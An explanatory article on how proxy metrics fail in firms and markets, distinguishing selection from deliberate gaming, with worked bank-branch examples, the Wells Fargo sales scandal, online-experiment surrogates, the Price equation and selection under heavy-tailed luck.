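# How proxy metrics fail in firms and markets: selection on the measured trait and deliberate gaming

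## Proxies, targets and two ways a proxy fails

A proxy metric is a measured quantity that stands in for something an organisation wants but cannot easily observe. Employers use sales counts to decide promotions, universities use citations to decide whom to hire, lenders use credit scores to decide on loans, and shoppers use star ratings to choose online sellers. These metrics often start out as fair guides but become less reliable once money or jobs depend on them. This problem is best known as Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart.

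A proxy can become a worse guide to its target once someone uses it to give rewards or make choices. John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, call this proxy failure, on the model of "market failure". A proxy can fail in this sense without becoming worthless. It can fail because people change what they do to raise their numbers. It can also fail without anyone changing what they do, when people whose habits happen to produce high numbers gradually replace people whose habits do not.

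### A branch that counts accounts

Suppose a bank branch wants profitable customers and scores its sales staff by the number of accounts each of them opens in a month. The branch is the evaluator, which is the person, firm or market process that rewards or chooses by a measure (John and colleagues say "regulator"). Profitable customers are its target, which is what the evaluator wants and is usually costly or slow to observe. The number of accounts opened is the proxy. Each salesperson is an agent, though in other settings the agent may be a firm, a seller or a product. True value can be counted in the same units as the score, here as accounts that go on to earn the bank money. The gap is the score minus the true value, so a salesperson who opens 20 accounts, of which 15 earn money, has a gap of 5.

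Why not score staff on profit directly? John and colleagues give three limits that push almost any evaluator towards a proxy.

One is what the evaluator can observe, which they call legibility. A customer's profitability becomes clear over years, through balances, fees and defaults, but the manager has to pay the staff this month. Even a perfect figure for the branch's total profit would not show who had earned it, so each salesperson could do less and rely on the others' work. French officials in Hanoi had the same problem in 1902, when they wanted to reduce the number of rats in the city. A continuous rat census was not feasible and would not have shown whom to pay, so they paid for dead rats, and later for rat tails.

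A perfect proxy would also have to predict everything that follows from opening an account, including which customers will lose their jobs, which will come back for a mortgage, and what interest rates will do. Nobody can build that measure, so any proxy can fail under conditions its designers did not foresee.

The manager also has to choose whom to promote and whom to let go. If those choices are consistent (if Ann ranks above Ben and Ben above Cara, then Ann ranks above Cara), they amount to placing everyone on a single scale. The manager can add complaints and customer surveys to the account count, but must still combine them into one ranking, which is itself a proxy.

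Large firms use these measures at several levels. In an example from John and colleagues, management wants profit and scores the sales department on revenue, while the department scores its salespeople on telephone calls. Revenue is therefore a proxy for management and a target for the head of sales. Salespeople who cut calls short to fit more in will raise the call count but may lower revenue. If revenue falls, the call count has failed as a proxy for the department, even though the salespeople have done well on their own target. A claim that a proxy has failed is therefore unclear unless it specifies whose target is meant.

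### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

Three sentences go by more or less the same name. Goodhart, who was Chief Adviser to the Bank of England, wrote his in 1975 about British monetary policy: "Any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..." According to McIntyre (2000), this happens in monetary policy because financial institutions can easily devise new types of asset. When a government controls one kind of money, banks soon switch to another.

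The American psychologist Donald Campbell had presented his version, or at least a version of the paper containing it, a little earlier, at a conference in Visegrád, Hungary, in May 1974. In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change*, which is about government programmes, Campbell (1976) wrote: "The more any quantitative social indicator is used for social decision-making ..." His police example, recounted in the article *Campbell's Law*, shows both kinds of damage. Officers whose superiors judge them by the share of crimes solved may fail to record complaints, or delay recording them until they have solved the case, which makes the statistic false. They may also press suspects to confess to crimes they did not commit in exchange for a plea bargain, which damages justice itself.

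The wording most people now quote comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. Her 1997 paper *‘Improving ratings’* discussed the spread of audit in British universities and drew on an earlier formulation by Keith Hoskin. Parker, Parsons and Azevedo, in *Goodhart’s Law*, a glossary entry for researchers, trace the sentence to her remarks on examination results: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The "target" here is the proxy, the number people aim at, and not the learning or profit the evaluator wanted.

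Goodhart's sentence describes a statistical relationship without mentioning motive, so it covers both people who cheat and populations that merely change. Campbell's treats the failure as a matter of degree and adds a harm that the other two leave out, damage to the activity being measured. Strathern's is the easiest to remember but probably the least useful in practice, because it implies that a measure stops being good as soon as someone aims at it, whereas John and colleagues stress that the failure is often only partial.

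### Selection and gaming

Selection occurs when differences in score change which agents are present or whose practices others copy. Gaming occurs when an agent deliberately changes its conduct to raise its score without a matching gain in the target.

The two can be impossible to tell apart on a monthly report. Suppose the branch has ten salespeople, each of whom works in one of three ways.

| Way of working | Accounts opened a month | Of these, profitable | Staff at the start | Staff two years later |
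|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 10 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Careful | 20 | 15 | 5 | 2 |
| Fast | 30 | 5 | 1 | 8 |

At the start, the average salesperson opens 17 accounts a month, of which 10 make money. The number of accounts opened is a reasonable guide to the number that are profitable, with a correlation of about 0.47 across the ten staff. Two years later, the average salesperson opens 28 accounts a month, of which 7 make money. The average gap between accounts opened and profitable accounts has grown from 7 to 21, and whenever two salespeople open different numbers of accounts, the one who opens more now earns the bank less.

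One way this can happen is that the manager dismisses the four slow salespeople and three of the careful ones, and hires seven people who had high counts at other banks. Nobody in the branch has changed how they work. The seven new hires have always worked fast, and may sincerely think they are good at the job.

In another possible history, nobody leaves. Seven of the original ten notice that bonuses depend on the number of accounts, so they begin signing up anyone who will take one, knowing that most of the accounts will stay empty. The averages are exactly the same as in the previous history. To find out which history happened, the manager would have to track individual people over the two years.

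John and colleagues recount that staff at the American bank Wells Fargo, under excessive sales incentives, opened additional accounts for customers without their knowledge and against their interest, which is clearly gaming. They also mention a large bank that set out to reward branch managers for customer satisfaction and was soon rewarding some of its least profitable branches. That outcome alone does not show whether the cause was gaming or selection. The managers may have begun to win goodwill at the bank's expense, or their branches may always have pleased customers at a loss and the bank merely started paying them for it.

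Some cases fall in between. A practice is a way of working that people can pass on, through training, imitation or a spin-off firm. Imagine a recruit who sits beside the branch's top scorer and copies her methods. The recruit's conduct changes, as it would in gaming, yet there is no scheme behind it; the recruit simply believes that this is how one sells accounts. What has spread is a practice, it has spread because it scores well, and so the case belongs with selection. (A recruit who copied the same methods knowing the accounts to be worthless would be gaming.)

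A salesperson can also drift into fast selling on their own, without planning to, if they are praised after busy days and hear nothing after careful ones. John and colleagues borrow the psychologist B. F. Skinner's idea of selection by consequences, in which rewards strengthen some of a person's actions and weaken others, much as natural selection does with traits. This too is selection in a loose sense, among one person's habits rather than among people. To a manager, imitation and unreflective learning both look like the same staff working differently. That observation rules out turnover as the whole explanation, but it does not establish gaming, which requires that the staff knew what they were doing.

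### Four ways the relationship can break

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, sort the failures differently, by how the statistical link between proxy and target gives way. Their simplest evaluator accepts every candidate whose score clears a threshold. They distinguish four variants:

- Regressional: choosing high scores also means choosing lucky or mistaken ones, so the people chosen turn out worse than their scores.
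- Extremal: at scores far outside the usual range, the relationship that held among ordinary scores no longer holds.
- Causal: the evaluator's own intervention breaks the link, as when head office opens a savings account automatically for every new customer and the count doubles without any new business.
- Adversarial: an agent with goals of its own acts in a way that breaks the link.

Selection on the score is enough to produce the regressional and extremal variants, even among agents who have never heard of the metric. The causal variant requires an act by the evaluator, but no bad faith from anyone. Only the adversarial variant requires an agent who is pursuing a different goal. The variants don't divide neatly into selection and gaming, because, as Manheim and Garrabrant point out, an adversarial agent can work through any of the other three. For example, a salesperson may game the count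 by pushing it into a range where it was never very informative.

It is disputed how much of this should be called Goodhart's law. The post *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that "adversarial" is too broad a category to be very useful, and that the regressional variant does not feel like what the original law was about. The second objection has some merit. Manheim and Garrabrant's model of the regressional variant assumes that the score equals the true value plus random, normally distributed noise. Under those assumptions, candidates above the threshold are still better on average than the rest, though their true value is on average lower than their score. A basketball team that drafts on height alone, an example from Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019), will get some tall players who are not very good, but will probably still do better than a team that drafts at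 random.

Manheim and Garrabrant say that this shortfall "cannot be avoided", while Demski and Garrabrant call it the easiest variant to beat. Both are right, since an evaluator who knows how noisy the score is can mark down high scores in advance, so that the gap remains but is expected. This depends on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same sum of value and error, and shows that when the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the target's (so that enormous errors are more common than enormous merit), score and value correlate negatively among the top scorers. Extremal failure is harder to foresee, because the relationship between proxy and target changes sharply at a point where the evaluator has little or no past data.

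### Where the pressure comes from, and what holds it back

John and colleagues name two conditions that together create pressure towards proxy failure. The first is feedback with consequences: the evaluator rewards or chooses agents by the proxy. If a branch counts accounts but ignores the count, this pressure is absent. The strength of the feedback is measured differently for each mechanism. For gaming, the measure is the stakes, meaning how much an agent gains or loses from a given change in its score. For selection, it is the selection intensity, meaning how many standard deviations the average score of those chosen lies above the average of all candidates.

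The second condition is that the system is complex enough to offer several ways to raise the score, some of which do nothing for the target. The manufacturer Lincoln Electric paid its typists by the keystroke, and typists apparently spent their lunch hours tapping the same key. This mismatch between the actions that raise the proxy and the actions that raise the target is called distortion. John and colleagues observe that the actions that raise only the proxy often seem to be easier. They also suspect that more complex systems fail more readily, but describe this as a hypothesis that still needs rigorous testing.

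Even when both conditions hold, pressure on a proxy does not always make it fail. Some schemes go so wrong that they are abandoned, as in Hanoi, where officials ended a rat bounty after tailless rats appeared around the city and residents began breeding rats to collect it. In other cases, scores inflate but remain useful. If every salesperson finds the same trick and the manager raises the required score to match, the ranking may be as informative as before. A proxy that depends directly on the target has little room to diverge from it, and an evaluator may reasonably accept a noisy measure when a better one costs too much. Competition can also restrain evaluators, since a bank that keeps rewarding worthless accounts loses money.

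A little pressure may even help the branch. If the manager had replaced the four slow salespeople with careful ones and stopped there, the average score would have risen from 17 to 21 and the number of profitable accounts from 10 to 14.

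## Measuring the gap and splitting it into turnover and behaviour

Whether pressure has helped or harmed the branch depends on what its manager counts as harm. People use "failure" for at least three different changes: scores can rise with no matching rise in value while still ranking agents correctly, the correlation between score and value can fall, or average value can fall. The table below takes four salespeople, each of whom opens two unprofitable accounts a month, and makes one change at a time.

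| What happens | Accounts opened | Profitable accounts | Mean gap | Correlation | Mean value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting position | 10, 12, 14, 16 | 8, 10, 12, 14 | 2 | 1.00 | 11 |
| All four open five extra empty accounts | 15, 17, 19, 21 | 8, 10, 12, 14 | 7 | 1.00 | 11 |
| The best passes credit for three sales to the weakest | 13, 12, 14, 13 | 8, 10, 12, 14 | 2 | 0.32 | 11 |
| All four swap two good accounts for two empty ones | 10, 12, 14, 16 | 6, 8, 10, 12 | 4 | 1.00 | 9 |

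If all four pad their counts, a manager who ranks them for promotion loses nothing, but a manager who pays a bonus for 16 accounts a month now pays it to three people instead of one for the same business.

Passing credit to a colleague, a practice with its own category in Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), doesn't change the average gap, because one person's score is now three too high and another's is three too low. But a manager who promotes the top scorer will still promote the wrong person. When all four employees swap good accounts for empty ones, their scores stay the same and still rank them correctly, but the branch loses eight profitable accounts a month.

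So no single figure detects all three. The correlation can also fall even when the count is as good a guide to each person's work as before. If a manager dismisses the lowest scorers, the remaining scores lie closer together, which usually lowers the correlation.

### Observing the target on a sample

To tell these changes apart, the manager needs figures for value for only a sample of accounts. The manager can get them by auditing some of the work, waiting for its outcome, or reserving a measure that does not affect pay.

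An audit should draw accounts at random, including those of staff whom nobody suspects. In November 2013 John Stumpf, the chief executive of Wells Fargo, asked how many employees the bank was dismissing for improper sales. It was about 1% of the branch banking workforce a year, which Stumpf and other executives took as evidence that nearly everyone behaved well. But the figure covered only the people the bank had caught. Outside lawyers later read 1,341 case files, which they chose to learn about managers in particular. Because the files were not a random sample, they are poor evidence of how often staff cheated, though they are good evidence of how it was done.

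Wells Fargo also had a delayed measure of value, the share of new current and savings accounts into which the customer had put more than a trivial sum. This funding rate fell from about 90% in 2005 to below 80% in 2012, as staff found the sales goals harder to meet. It had passed 95% by 2016, after the bank slowed the growth of the goals and paid more attention to misconduct. In every year from 2008, the rate was lower in January, when the bank ran a sales campaign, than in the average month. The rate is only a partial measure of value, because a customer may have an innocent reason for leaving an account empty and a funded account may still lose the bank money. Even so, its fall was a warning sign years before the scandal became public.

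A check like this works best while it doesn't affect anyone's pay. From 2010, district managers at Wells Fargo had to reach a funding rate of 85% or risk a cut in their incentive pay. Some bankers moved customers' money between accounts, or deposited and withdrew their own, to make new accounts look funded. Consultants later identified about 1.5 million accounts, opened between May 2011 and July 2015, that bankers might have funded this way. One branch manager falsified customers' telephone numbers so that the bank could not survey them. Wells Fargo's investigators recalculated the Los Angeles funding rate without the suspect accounts to see how far the faked deposits had distorted it, and found the same trends.

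### What online experiments add

Online businesses can check proxies against targets more thoroughly than a bank branch can, because they run thousands of randomised experiments. In an A/B test, a company shows a product change to a random group of users and compares them with users who do not see it. The agent here is the change. The target might be whether people still use the service in six months, and the proxy how much they click in the first week.

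*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collects the views of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Most thought it rare for a change to help in the short run and harm in the long run, or the reverse. In 95% of 200 tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months. The exceptions cluster in a few areas, including content quality. Facebook removed some of its quality filters, such as the one against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active.

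Facebook learned this only because it left the experiment running. The experts agreed that validating a short-term predictor requires at least some long experiments. Even those give a skewed sample, because teams usually stop tests early when the effects are very large. One participant also described how a good predictor can stop working when a team notices that engagement at 7 days predicts engagement at 60 days and starts sending users a notification every seven days.

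That team has broken the relationship its forecast relied on. Forecasting a delayed outcome from early measures requires two assumptions, which *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) calls surrogacy and comparability. Surrogacy means that, once you know the early measures, knowing the treatment doesn't help you predict the outcome. Comparability means that the early measures and the outcome are related in the new experiment as they were in the older data. In the bank's case, surrogacy would require two sales methods with the same funding rate to produce equally valuable accounts, however the money got there, and faked deposits violate that requirement.

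Chance can also make a proxy look better than it is. If the group that sees a change happens to contain more keen shoppers, both its clicks and its later spending will look good, even if the change did nothing. Provenzano (2026), in *The Noise Is the Signal*, studied this shared error in an archive of 262 experiments with 69 candidate proxies, where only about 10% of the variation in measured effects on the target was real. To correct for the shared error, Provenzano split each experiment's customers at random into two halves and measured the proxy on one half and the target on the other. When Provenzano instead used the same customers to make a decision and to measure its payoff, the apparent payoff of one selection method rose from 0.249 to 0.562. A bank manager could likewise score staff on half of their customers and audit the other half.

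Other researchers have tried to estimate the shared error and subtract it, but Provenzano found that this can backfire when choosing among proxies. Metrics that correlate closely with the target across individual customers have more shared error. In this archive they also tended to be better proxies, so subtracting the error threw away useful information. In simulations that matched the archive, a method that left the error in ranked two candidate proxies correctly 82% of the time, against 64% for the most aggressive correction. A mild correction, which adjusted only for noise in the proxy, did best at 85%. These figures come from a single archive, and the advantage over the aggressive correction would shrink or reverse with enough experiments or a less noisy target.

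In many tests the company can observe the target, but too imprecisely to rely on it alone. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, works out how to combine the target and the proxy in a weighted average. The weight on the target should rise with the size of the experiment, and the weight on the proxy should rise with its quality. In Chou's simulation, the formula gives the proxy a weight of about 0.93 when each group has 1,000 users and 0.11 when each has 20,000. The two measures have different scales, so the direction of the change matters more than the exact weights. A manager with a small audit is in much the same position, and can give the audit more weight as it grows.

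In *PROXIMA*, Amudala (2026) argues that correlation is too narrow a test when the only decision is whether to launch. The paper's scoring system also counts how often a proxy points in the right direction overall and how often it points in the wrong direction for some segment of users. In 50 simulated advertising experiments, a proxy whose effects correlated at only 0.42 with the longer-term effects gave the right launch decision every time. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because all 50 experiments were random slices of one real trial in which the advertising worked, so launching everything would also have been right every time.

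### The Price equation

Suppose the branch has audited its accounts at two dates and found that the average gap has grown. An equation from evolutionary biology, published by George Price in 1970, splits that growth into a part due to turnover and a part due to changed behaviour. *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (Frank, 2012) derives it in a few lines.

Divide the staff into groups. For each group, let q be its share of the staff at the start and q′ its share at the end, and let g and g′ be its average gap at those dates. The branch's mean gap is the sum, over all groups, of share times gap. Therefore:

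change in mean gap = Σ q′g′ − Σ qg

Now add and subtract Σ q′g, which is the mean gap the branch would have had with its new mix of staff and their old behaviour:

change in mean gap = (Σ q′g − Σ qg) + (Σ q′g′ − Σ q′g)

Collecting terms gives the Price equation:

change in mean gap = Σ (q′ − q)g + Σ q′(g′ − g)

The selection term, Σ (q′ − q)g, holds each group's gap at its old level and changes only the mix of groups. The within-agent term, Σ q′(g′ − g), holds the mix at its new level and changes only the gaps.

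Biologists usually write the selection term as a covariance. Let w be a group's growth factor, its headcount at the end divided by its headcount at the start, and let W be the same ratio for the whole branch. A group's new share is then q′ = qw/W, and the selection term is Cov(w, g)/W, with each group weighted by its starting share. The term is positive when groups with larger gaps tend to grow faster, and zero when growth and gap are uncorrelated.

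### Straight sellers and pushers

A hypothetical branch starts with 100 salespeople, of whom 80 are straight sellers and 20 are pushers. Straight sellers score 10 and are worth 10, so their gap is 0. Pushers score 14 and are worth 6, so their gap is 8. The initial mean gap is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 8 = 1.6.

Over the next year, 20 straight sellers leave and the manager hires 20 pushers in their place, so the mix moves from 80/20 to 60/40. The straight sellers who stay also start to push a little. They now score 11 and are worth 9.5, a gap of 1.5. The pushers carry on as before. The mean gap becomes 0.6 × 1.5 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.1, a rise of 2.5. The Price equation divides the rise as follows:

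- Turnover: (0.6 − 0.8) × 0 + (0.4 − 0.2) × 8 = 1.6
- Behaviour: 0.6 × (1.5 − 0) + 0.4 × (8 − 8) = 0.9

The covariance gives the same answer for turnover. The growth factors are 60/80 = 0.75 for straight sellers and 40/20 = 2 for pushers. Total headcount is unchanged, so the average growth factor, W, is 1. The average of growth factor times gap is 0.2 × 2 × 8 = 3.2. Subtracting the product of the two averages, 1 × 1.6, leaves 1.6.

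The manager can also split score and value separately.

| | Start | End | Change | From turnover | From behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 10.8 | 12.2 | +1.4 | +0.8 | +0.6 |
| Mean value | 9.2 | 8.1 | −1.1 | −0.8 | −0.3 |
| Mean gap | 1.6 | 4.1 | +2.5 | +1.6 | +0.9 |

Turnover caused most of the loss in value. Two-thirds of the 0.9 from changes in behaviour was score inflation, and the other third came from worse accounts.

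Turnover is also easier to measure. If managers can tell the two kinds of seller apart, they can get the shares by counting and need to estimate only the gaps. Suppose audits estimate each kind's average gap at each date with a standard error of 0.5, and the errors are independent. The turnover figure of 1.6 has a standard error of about 0.14, while the behaviour figure of 0.9 has one of about 0.51. With audits of that size, the manager could be confident about the turnover figure but could not rule out that behaviour had made no difference.

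### The same arithmetic for firms

Economists use almost the same calculation to find out why an industry has become more productive. Its firms may have improved, or more productive firms may now employ a larger share of its workers. According to its abstract, *Mechanisms of Schumpeterian competition* reinterprets such studies as uses of Price's equation. Holm (2014), in *The significance of structural transformation to productivity growth*, shows how the terms correspond. A firm's share of employment replaces a group's share of staff, and its output per worker replaces the gap. The "between" term measures the effect of workers moving between surviving firms, the "within" term measures change inside those firms, and separate terms cover firms that enter or exit.

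Economists disagree about the weights. The most common method, by Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan, weights changes inside firms by the firms' starting shares instead of their final ones. For the branch, that makes the behaviour term 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2. Turnover is still 1.6, so the two add up to 2.8, which is 0.3 too much. A cross term, the change in share times the change in gap, removes the excess by adding −0.2 × 1.5 = −0.3. It is negative because the group whose gap grew also shrank.

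Melitz and Polanec (2015), in *Dynamic Olley-Pakes productivity decomposition with entry and exit*, give the formulas for this method and two older ones, by Griliches and Regev and by Baily, Hulten and Campbell. Each method gives the following results for the branch, with the two kinds of seller in place of firms.

| Method | Turnover | Behaviour | Cross term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 1.6 | 0.9 | none |
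| Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan | 1.6 | 1.2 | −0.3 |
| Griliches and Regev | 1.45 | 1.05 | none |
| Baily, Hulten and Campbell | 1.3 | 1.2 | none |

Each of the four rows adds up to 2.5, and none is wrong. The mean gap would fall by 0.9 if the present staff went back to their old habits, whereas it would have risen by 1.2 if nobody had left and the straight sellers had changed their habits anyway. A manager considering retraining the current staff probably wants the 0.9.

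With payroll records, the manager can follow individual people instead of kinds of seller. Holm's version of the equation compares both joiners and leavers with the branch's starting average of 1.6. The new pushers add 0.2 × (8 − 1.6) = 1.28, the departure of the straight sellers adds 0.2 × (1.6 − 0) = 0.32, and the people who stayed add 0.9. Turnover again adds 1.6 in total, but most of that now appears as a hiring problem.

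Melitz and Polanec object to comparing new firms with an old industry average. In a growing industry, a new firm can be less productive than its current rivals and still beat the industry average from five years earlier. In Slovenian manufacturing, output per worker (in revenue terms) rose by about 50 log points between 1995 and 2000, and the Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan method attributes 9.9 of those points to new firms. Melitz and Polanec compare new firms with surviving firms in the same year, and get −2.3. They also find that the shift of workers towards better surviving firms added 12 points, more than double what either rival method gives.

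The same choice changes the result for the branch. The 80 people who stayed had a mean gap of 2 at the start and 3.125 at the end. If we compare new hires and leavers with them, hiring accounts for 0.975 of the rise, departures for 0.4, and the people who stayed for 1.125. Turnover therefore accounts for 1.375 of the rise instead of 1.6, even though the data are the same.

A bank with many branches must also decide at what level to split the change. Holm found that, in Danish data, workers moving from manufacturing into services, where output per worker is typically lower, hid some of the selection among firms within each industry. A bank expanding in one region could make a similar mistake by blaming its branch managers' hiring for an increase that came from the region's larger share of the staff. Holm splits the change between industries first and then between the firms within each one,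 and a bank can do the same with regions and staff.

### What the split cannot settle

The length of the interval also affects the result. According to Holm, summing one-year splits is likely to show more selection among existing firms than a single split over the whole period, and a long interval leaves out firms that entered and left in between. This matters for a business with high staff turnover. In Wells Fargo's branch network, annual staff turnover was at least 30% every year from 2011 to 2015 and reached 41% in 2012, so a two-year comparison would leave out many people who joined and left between the two counts. Comparisons between branches should at least use the same interval.

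Copying causes a different problem. Suppose the 20 straight sellers who left had instead stayed and copied the pushers. The mix would still have moved from 80/20 to 60/40, and the mean gap would still have risen from 1.6 to 4.1. A split by person would put turnover at 0 and behaviour at 2.5, because copying a colleague counts as a change in behaviour. A split by way of selling would still give 1.6 and 0.9, because it treats pushing as a practice that has become more common. The difference between the two splits shows how much of the rise came from existing staff switching methods, so both are worth calculating.

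Wells Fargo's investigators found that employees copied bad practices from managers and colleagues, and took them along when they changed branches. One manager on the East Coast had learned on the West Coast to present debit cards as if they came with an account. In a split by person, this manager's arrival would count as entry, and anyone in the new branch who copied the practice would count under behaviour.

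The Price equation holds for any two sets of figures, whatever produced them, and critics have dismissed it as a tautology. Frank agrees that it is one, but argues that much of mathematics consists of restating a total in a more useful form. The equation does not identify causes, and it cannot be used to predict next year's figures without further assumptions. In the example, the straight sellers may have left because they retired, and the bank may have hired pushers because nobody else applied. The 0.9 for behaviour is whatever remains after turnover, so it could reflect scheming, honest imitation, or a local recession that made the same accounts less profitable. To find out whether the count was responsible, the bank would need something like an experiment, such as dropping it from the pay formula in some randomly chosen branches.

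## Predicting the effect of picking the top scorers once

To forecast with the Price equation, the manager has to assume something about how score and value vary together among the candidates. In the simplest case, the manager keeps or promotes the highest scorers once, and nobody changes how they work. The within-agent term is then zero, so the selection term is the whole effect.

### Score as value plus luck

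Suppose each salesperson's score is their true value plus luck, both measured relative to the branch average, so an average person has 0 of each. Suppose also that value and luck are independent and that each follows a normal distribution with a variance of 1.

Value and luck are unrelated, so their variances add up, giving scores a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. Value supplies half of that variance, so on average half of a score's distance above the mean is value and half is luck. People who score 3 have an average value of 1.5.

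Choosing the top 10% of a normal distribution gives a selection intensity of 1.755. The mean score of those chosen is therefore 1.755 × 1.41 = 2.48, and their mean value is half that.

| Chosen | Selection intensity | Mean score | Mean value | Mean gap | Correlation of score and value among the chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Top 10% | 1.755 | 2.48 | 1.24 | 1.24 | 0.38 |
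| Top 1% | 2.665 | 3.77 | 1.88 | 1.88 | 0.30 |

As selection gets stricter, the gap widens and the correlation falls by more than half, but value keeps rising. A manager who watched only the gap or the correlation would conclude that the count was failing, even though it had picked out better staff. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* proves that if luck is normally distributed, the correlation approaches zero extremely slowly.

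If luck changes from year to year, the top 10% will score 1.24 on average next year, half their average this year, even if they all work as before. Statisticians call this drop regression to the mean, and a manager could easily mistake it for complacency.

The manager can reduce the problem by averaging several counts. If luck is independent across four counts, the luck in their average has a variance of only 0.25. The top 10% by this average have a mean score of 1.96 and a mean value of 1.57, close to the 1.755 the manager would get by observing value directly. Averaging doesn't remove luck that persists from one count to the next, such as having a desk next to the only door.

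### When padding is a fixed trait

Luck of this kind adds to the score without affecting value. Padding can do worse, because a salesperson who spends the morning opening empty accounts has less time for real customers. Let A be a person's ability to win good accounts and G their fixed habit of padding. Each padded account adds one to the score and takes k away from value:

score = A + G

value = A − kG

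The gap is therefore (1 + k)G. Nobody in this model changes their conduct, so any harm comes from selection.

If A and G follow normal curves, choosing the top scorers changes mean value by

selection intensity × Cov(score, value) / standard deviation of score

The intensity and the standard deviation are both positive, so the covariance decides whether value rises or falls. If ability and padding are unrelated, it is

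Cov(A + G, A − kG) = Var(A) − k Var(G)

Selecting on the score therefore lowers value when k Var(G) is greater than Var(A). This happens when padding varies a lot between people, or does a lot of damage, compared with how much their ability varies. Animal breeders call such a side effect a correlated response, in which choosing parents for one trait changes another in proportion to the genetic covariance between the two.

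For example, if Var(A) is 1 and Var(G) is 0.5, the standard deviation of the score is √1.5, or 1.22, and the top 10% have a mean score of 2.15. Ability supplies two-thirds of the variance, so it accounts for 1.43 of that mean, and padding accounts for the other 0.72.

- If k = 1, mean value among the chosen is 1.43 − 0.72, a rise of about 0.72.
- If k = 3, it is 1.43 − 3 × 0.72, a fall of about 0.72.

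The manager sees the same scores and picks the same people in both cases, but the effect on value changes sign at k = 2. Stricter selection makes the effect larger without changing its direction, so taking the top 1% would raise or lower value by 1.09, depending on the case.

Adding luck to the score doesn't change whether selection raises or lowers value, because luck is unrelated to value, but it shrinks the effect. With luck of variance 1, the rise or fall of 0.72 shrinks to about 0.56. When the covariance is negative, selecting on a noisier count therefore does less harm, and averaging the count over several months does more harm because it reduces the noise.

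Ability and padding may also be correlated, which adds the term (1 − k) Cov(A, G) to the covariance between score and value. If the best sellers tend to pad less, Cov(A, G) is negative. With k = 3 and Cov(A, G) = −0.3, the covariance between score and value becomes 1 + 0.6 − 1.5 = 0.1, and selection raises value slightly. The manager can estimate this covariance without measuring A and G separately by auditing a random sample of staff, though a small sample may not show whether it is positive or negative.

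The calculation covers a single round of selection from existing people. If recruits learn their habits from those who were chosen, the change can build up over later rounds. A similar condition applies when staff choose how much to pad their scores.

### Luck with heavy tails

Extreme luck is very rare under a normal curve, but it is more common in many markets because one early success brings publicity or referrals that lead to the next. According to Warwick Business School's *Why following the market leader might not be your best business strategy*, Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu found that the best and worst results in many commercial settings owe a lot to luck. In their 2012 paper, they argue that an extreme result can indicate an unreliable performer, in which case the top performers are not the most impressive.

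Suppose half the bank's salespeople work in settled neighbourhoods, where luck has a variance of 0.25. The other half work beside building sites, where one employer may send in a hundred new customers or none, and luck has a variance of 9. True value has a variance of 1 in both groups, and the manager doesn't know who works where.

| Score | Chance that the person works beside a building site | Expected value |
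|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 0.57 |
| 2 | 59% | 0.78 |
| 3 | 89% | 0.53 |
| 4 | 99% | 0.43 |

A manager should expect less of someone who scores 4 than of someone who scores 1. A 4 is so unlikely in a settled neighbourhood that it is mostly evidence that the person works at the building sites. If the manager knew where each person worked, they could solve this problem by marking down the scores from the building sites much more heavily.

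In *When More Selection is Worse*, Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017) work out which kinds of luck cause this problem when an evaluator accepts everyone above a cut-off. In their model, half of the candidates have a skill of 1, the others have a skill of 0, and each candidate's score is skill plus luck. The table compares normally distributed luck with a variance of 1 to luck from a t-distribution with one degree of freedom, a bell-shaped curve with tails so heavy that its variance is infinite.

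| Cut-off | Skilled share of those who pass, normal luck | Skilled share of those who pass, heavy-tailed luck | Candidates who pass, heavy-tailed luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 67% | 37.5% |
| 2 | 87% | 63% | 19.9% |
| 3 | 94% | 59% | 12.5% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 53% | 3.3% |

If luck is normally distributed, a higher cut-off always gives a better group. But if luck is heavy-tailed, the evaluator does best by accepting more than a third of the candidates, and a very strict cut-off is little better than choosing at random.

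To pass a cut-off of 10, a skilled candidate needs luck of at least 9 and an unskilled one needs at least 10. Under a normal curve, luck of 10 is thousands of times rarer than luck of 9, so nearly everyone who passes is skilled. In the heavy-tailed case, luck of 10 is only about 10% rarer. Denrell and colleagues prove that, as the cut-off rises, the skilled share falls back to its starting level of one half if and only if luck is "long-tailed". This means that if luck exceeds some huge amount, it almost certainly exceeds that amount by more than one.

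As long as luck is unrelated to value, a cut-off cannot do worse than a lottery, because a better candidate always has at least as good a chance of passing. But *On Goodhart's law* explains that when luck follows a power law, score and value can be negatively correlated among those who pass, because people who needed more luck to pass also tend to exceed the cut-off by more. With a cut-off of 6 and one of the paper's power laws, candidates worth 1 who pass score 9.3 on average, while candidates worth 0 who pass score 10. An evaluator can then use the score to draw up a shortlist but should choose the winner some other way.

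The same paper gives a rough rule for how selective to be when luck follows a power law and value has an upper limit. If score and value have a correlation of 0.9 among all candidates, taking fewer than about the top 49% can be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.99, the limit is 14%. Safely taking the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995, which few business metrics come close to.

The rule is much too pessimistic for other distributions. When value and luck both follow power laws, the damage starts much later, and when value has the heavier tail, the score becomes an almost perfect guide at the very top. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) calls this case benign and distinguishes it from a weak form, in which further selection is useless, and a strong form, in which it is harmful. A few enormous scores alone are therefore no reason to distrust a metric. The manager has to find out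 whether enormous value or enormous luck produced them, but a random audit will probably miss the people at the top because there are so few of them.

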